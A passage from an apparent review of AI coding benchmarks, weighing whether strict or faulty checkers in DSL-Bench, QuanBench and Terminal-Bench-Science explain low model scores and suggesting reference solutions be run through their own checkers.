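**Strict checkers** can't explain the low scores on GeoCodeBench, which gives credit for every test passed. In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the 11 languages whose checkers fully execute the programs, and the language effect stayed at 78%. The large differences between languages therefore don't come from mixing two kinds of checker. But individual checkers may still reject good answers. *QuanBench* only allows a circuit to use gates that also appear in the reference solution, so it could reject the `ry` circuit in the example above if the stored solution uses `h`. The checker for Behavior Tree XML may also reject good answers, because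 it looks at the structure of the tree instead of running a robot. Models got under 1% right in this language, even though it has a familiar syntax and little specialised vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to badly arranged trees, which is plausible, but two differently arranged trees can sometimes produce the same behaviour.

Faulty tasks are a particular worry where every model scores zero. Zhou and colleagues inspected 20 outputs per language to see whether the checker's verdicts made sense. For Nextflow, UFL and OpenQASM 3, there were no passing programs to inspect, so they couldn't confirm that the checker ever accepts a correct one. Running each reference solution through its own checker and publishing the results would take little effort and show whether it does.

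Later models' much better results on Terminal-Bench-Science limit how many failures this explanation can account for. GPT-6 Astra passed 68.1% of its runs, so at most 31.9% of the tasks can be impossible, assuming that its passes were genuine and the tasks hadn't changed. Claude Opus 5 had failed 70% of its runs in August, so more than half of those failures must have been on tasks that an agent could solve.
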